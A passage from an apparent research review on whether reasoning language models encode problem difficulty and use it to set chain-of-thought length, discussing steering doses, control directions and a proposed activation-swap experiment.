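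They then ran the shuffled prompt and replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from the correct prompt. Doing this at one layer and every later layer made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Doing it at one layer alone produced 1.4% of that gain in a Qwen model and none in a Llama model, presumably because later layers attend to the shuffled examples again. So even replacing the state exactly at one layer can fail when the relevant information is available elsewhere. A null result from steering one layer therefore can't show that the model doesn't use difficulty information.

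### Natural and unnatural doses

Shih and colleagues also steered the same prompts with an averaged task vector. At full size, it produced 54% of the reference gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for the correct and shuffled prompts. When they shrank the vectors to that size, the effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%.

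A vector that steers well at a large dose can therefore seem to have no effect at a natural one, which weakens the null result. The same finding weakens the positive result, because an effect that appears only at a large dose does not show that the model uses the direction on ordinary questions.

Differences in steering strength may explain more of the disagreement than is apparent from the headline numbers. The smallest nonzero strength that Sheng and colleagues used on Qwen-based models was 0.05. At that strength, the additions sum to about 1.4 times the hard-minus-easy vector by the last of the 7B model's 28 layers, assuming that the vectors are equally long. Raising the strength from −0.05 to 0.05 increased reasoning length on science questions by 17%, from 6,244 to 7,326 tokens. On writing programs, the task closest to Codeforces, it increased reasoning length by 5%, from 8,747 to 9,195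 tokens.

The null result makes a rise of more than about 3% unlikely, so the two experiments differ by only a few percentage points on programming problems at a modest dose. Matching the doses properly would require measuring both on the same scale, such as the change each causes in a shared difficulty probe's reading.

### Controls that also carry information

Shih and colleagues show that a random direction can be a weak control. They compared each task vector with four other directions of the same norm, three that carried information about a task and one that was random.

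| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Informative comparison directions | All at or below 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Random direction | At or below 0.09 | 0.18 |

These figures are shares of the reference gain. In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, that vector worked three times as well as the random direction, but all three informative directions, including one from a different task, worked even better. The comparison with the random direction is therefore weaker evidence of a specific effect than it seems.

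Most of the positive evidence on difficulty comes from Qwen-based models, so a control direction that carries topic or prompt length matters especially there.

Another control is to change the output format. Chen and colleagues did this to check whether their vector suppressed tool use or only the word "Code" in the heading. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector still removed 70% of tool calls when they renamed the heading "Action_B", and 64% when they replaced headings with a structured data format. A vector built in the structured format removed only 16% of calls when they switched back to headings. So the effect went beyond the word but still depended on the format. The equivalent test for reasoning length would be to change the chain's opening word.

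### What each result says about the hypotheses

The table compares the main findings with what each hypothesis would lead one to expect.

| Finding | Control | Separate signals | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard-minus-easy vector changes length | Expected | Expected if the vector contains length | Expected if it shifts the stopping margin |
| A length-adjusted difficulty direction does not | Unexpected, unless the adjustment or a weak push explains it | Expected | Expected if it leaves the margin alone |
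| Vectors from long and short answers to the same question change length | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| Steering that starts after 5,000 tokens shortens the chain | Requires a plan that the model keeps revising | Possible | Expected |

The experiments by Lee and colleagues add little to this comparison, because the researchers scaled heads in the last layer and the effect on length changed sign between models.

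The stopping hypothesis fits every row, partly because it predicts so little about difficulty. Almost any direction could affect what happens during the chain. The separate-signals hypothesis makes a riskier prediction about the length-adjusted direction, and that prediction has held so far in one model, on the problems described above. The control hypothesis needs the most extra assumptions, though none is far-fetched.

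Some evidence suggests that difficulty acts through what the model writes. Gjølbye and colleagues had three small language models label each sentence of the reasoning on programming problems. In the distilled 7B model, after adjustment for length, the rate of strategy changes statistically accounted for 82% of the link between difficulty and how direct a path the hidden states took, and the rate of expressions of doubt accounted for 98%. These figures can add up to more than 100% because they come from separate analyses of overlapping behaviours.

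If a hard problem leads the model to abandon more approaches, the chain can grow longer without an internal difficulty estimate causing it. But the analysis cannot show the direction of causation, because the labels and hidden states come from the same text. It also measures how direct the reasoning path is, not its length.

The timing is also ambiguous. On programming problems, the link between difficulty and path directness was nearly at full strength within the first 10% of the chain in all six reasoning models. The models may respond to difficulty from the start, or they may already have tried an approach and dropped it, since the first 10% of a 10,000-token chain is 1,000 tokens. In mathematics, the link built up gradually in three of the six models.

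### A more decisive experiment

Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows what strong evidence would look like. They trained a 7B model to track a small system through a series of moves, writing down its state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped the model's internal record of this bit but left the written text unchanged.

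If the model uses that record, it should apply the next move to the flipped state. It did so in 80% of cases for one system and 91% for another, compared with about 2% after edits of the same complexity in random or orthogonal directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's prediction usually changed to match, so the edit did not simply push the model towards a particular answer.

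No exact rule connects difficulty to reasoning length, but a similar test is possible. It would require two directions in the same model, one for difficulty and one for length. An experimenter could derive the length direction from long and short answers to the same question. Sheng and colleagues applied a length probe to their hard-minus-easy vector and found that the vector overlaps with the length information the probe detects, but this doesn't show whether the model converts difficulty into length.

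To test that, one could proceed in four steps:

1. Pair a hard question with an easy one that usually gets an equally long chain.
2. At an early layer, replace the easy question's value along the difficulty direction with the hard question's value, at all of the question's tokens.
3. Apply length probes at that layer and at later ones, before the model writes anything.
4. Let the model answer, and compare the length of its reasoning with that of an unedited run.

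The same procedure should then run in reverse, swapping length values between questions of equal difficulty and reading difficulty in the later layers.

The control hypothesis predicts that changing difficulty will change the later length readings and then the chain, while changing length will have little effect on encoded difficulty. The separate-signals hypothesis predicts that only the length swap will change the chain. The stopping hypothesis predicts that a swap made only in the question will have little lasting effect, and that the same swap late in the chain will have more.

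If encoded difficulty sets thinking length, as the control hypothesis holds, two questions with equally long chains will tend to have similar values along the direction that controls length, so the swap in the first step may change too little. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with pairs that differ in both difficulty and length.

In those pairs, overlap between the directions will change the length reading immediately, as in the two-dimensional example, where a push of 2 along difficulty moved the length readout by 1.2. Readings at later layers are more informative, and they can be compared with the first because length probes predict a number of tokens at every layer. If the edit adds 500 tokens to the prediction at the edited layer and still adds about 500 at later layers, overlap is enough to explain the increase. If the increase grows to 2,000 tokens over the following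 layers, and the model then writes a correspondingly longer chain of thought, later layers are probably using difficulty to set length.
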